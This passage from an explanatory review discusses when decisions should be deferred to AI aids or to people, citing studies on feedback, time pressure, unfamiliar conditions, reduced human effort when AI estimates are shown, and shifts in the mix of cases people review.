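Feedback probably helps only when people can see something to learn from. Trivia players could learn which AI was good at what, and what its bad explanations looked like, but the aid's errors in the button task were random, so there was no pattern to learn. In three studies with data on individual trials, Berger and colleagues also found that people came to follow the better AI only when there were informative signals.

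Feedback can also mislead by being incomplete. A bail judge may hear about a released defendant who committed a crime, but can't find out that a detained one would have behaved well. An aid needs feedback as much as a person does, so where the right answers are missing or arrive years late, it is hard to use the aid's record to justify letting it choose.

### Little time and unfamiliar conditions

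Lack of time can favour the aid even when the person has better judgement, as it does near V1 during takeoff. This advantage depends on how much harm a delay would do, not on how fast people are. A radiologist takes far longer than an algorithm to read a mammogram, but a delay of a day rarely changes the outcome, so there is time to defer to the radiologist.

Deferring to a person also works only if someone answers in time. Where that is unlikely, people can contribute more beforehand. For example, they can set rules for how driverless taxis handle traffic lights that go dark in a power cut, or give complete instructions to a coding agent that asks questions too late.

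The cases only partly support the usual argument that people cope with unfamiliar conditions better than machines. People coped better only where they had another source of information, as buyers did with new car parts. When researchers reduced the quality of the photographs, the AI's accuracy fell by 23 points and people's by about 24.

Unfamiliar conditions are a more serious problem for the rule that chooses between person and aid, because it depends on a record of how the two perform together, and that record may no longer apply. CoDoC did well at a new US screening centre after learning from local cases, which suggests that such a rule can be relearned locally if outcomes are known soon enough. Until there is a new record, the theorem by Peng and colleagues applies again, and the old thresholds are not guaranteed to do even as well as the weaker of the two.

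### Whether people change when the aid decides

People may put in less effort when an aid is involved, and they may see a different mix of cases. Either change could invalidate calculations that assume people will answer as they did before.

Agarwal and colleagues measured effort directly and found that people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was completely certain than when its estimate was 50%. Averaged over all statements, seeing the AI's estimate reduced effort by 9% to 11%. The researchers cite an earlier study by Dell'Acqua in which a more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40%, so the size of the effect evidently depends a lot on the type of work.

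The drop in effort did little harm in the fact-checking experiment. The researchers estimate that it made people's own judgement about 0.1 points less accurate overall, and 2.7 points less accurate on statements that the AI rated very likely to be false. This is somewhat reassuring about showing people the AI's answer. The effect appeared larger in the German screening data for mammograms that the AI had tagged "normal", and a careless reading of those can miss a cancer.

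Automating the confident cases removes the temptation to skim them, but it also changes the mix of cases that people see, and a lopsided mix made people less accurate in the galaxy experiment. Agarwal's group told participants who received only the uncertain statements that 57% of these were true, and those participants were about as accurate as the first stage of the experiment had predicted. There was no comparison group without this information, so we can't tell whether it made the difference, but the result suggests that a change in the mix need not do much harm if people know about it.

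How people feel about the arrangement may matter more over time than in a short experiment. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies of people working with automated agents and found that researchers have paid little attention to how such teams develop in the long term. A radiologist who reads only referred scans for five years might become expert at difficult cases or get worse at recognising a normal scan, and researchers can't tell which from an experiment with 30 cases in one sitting.
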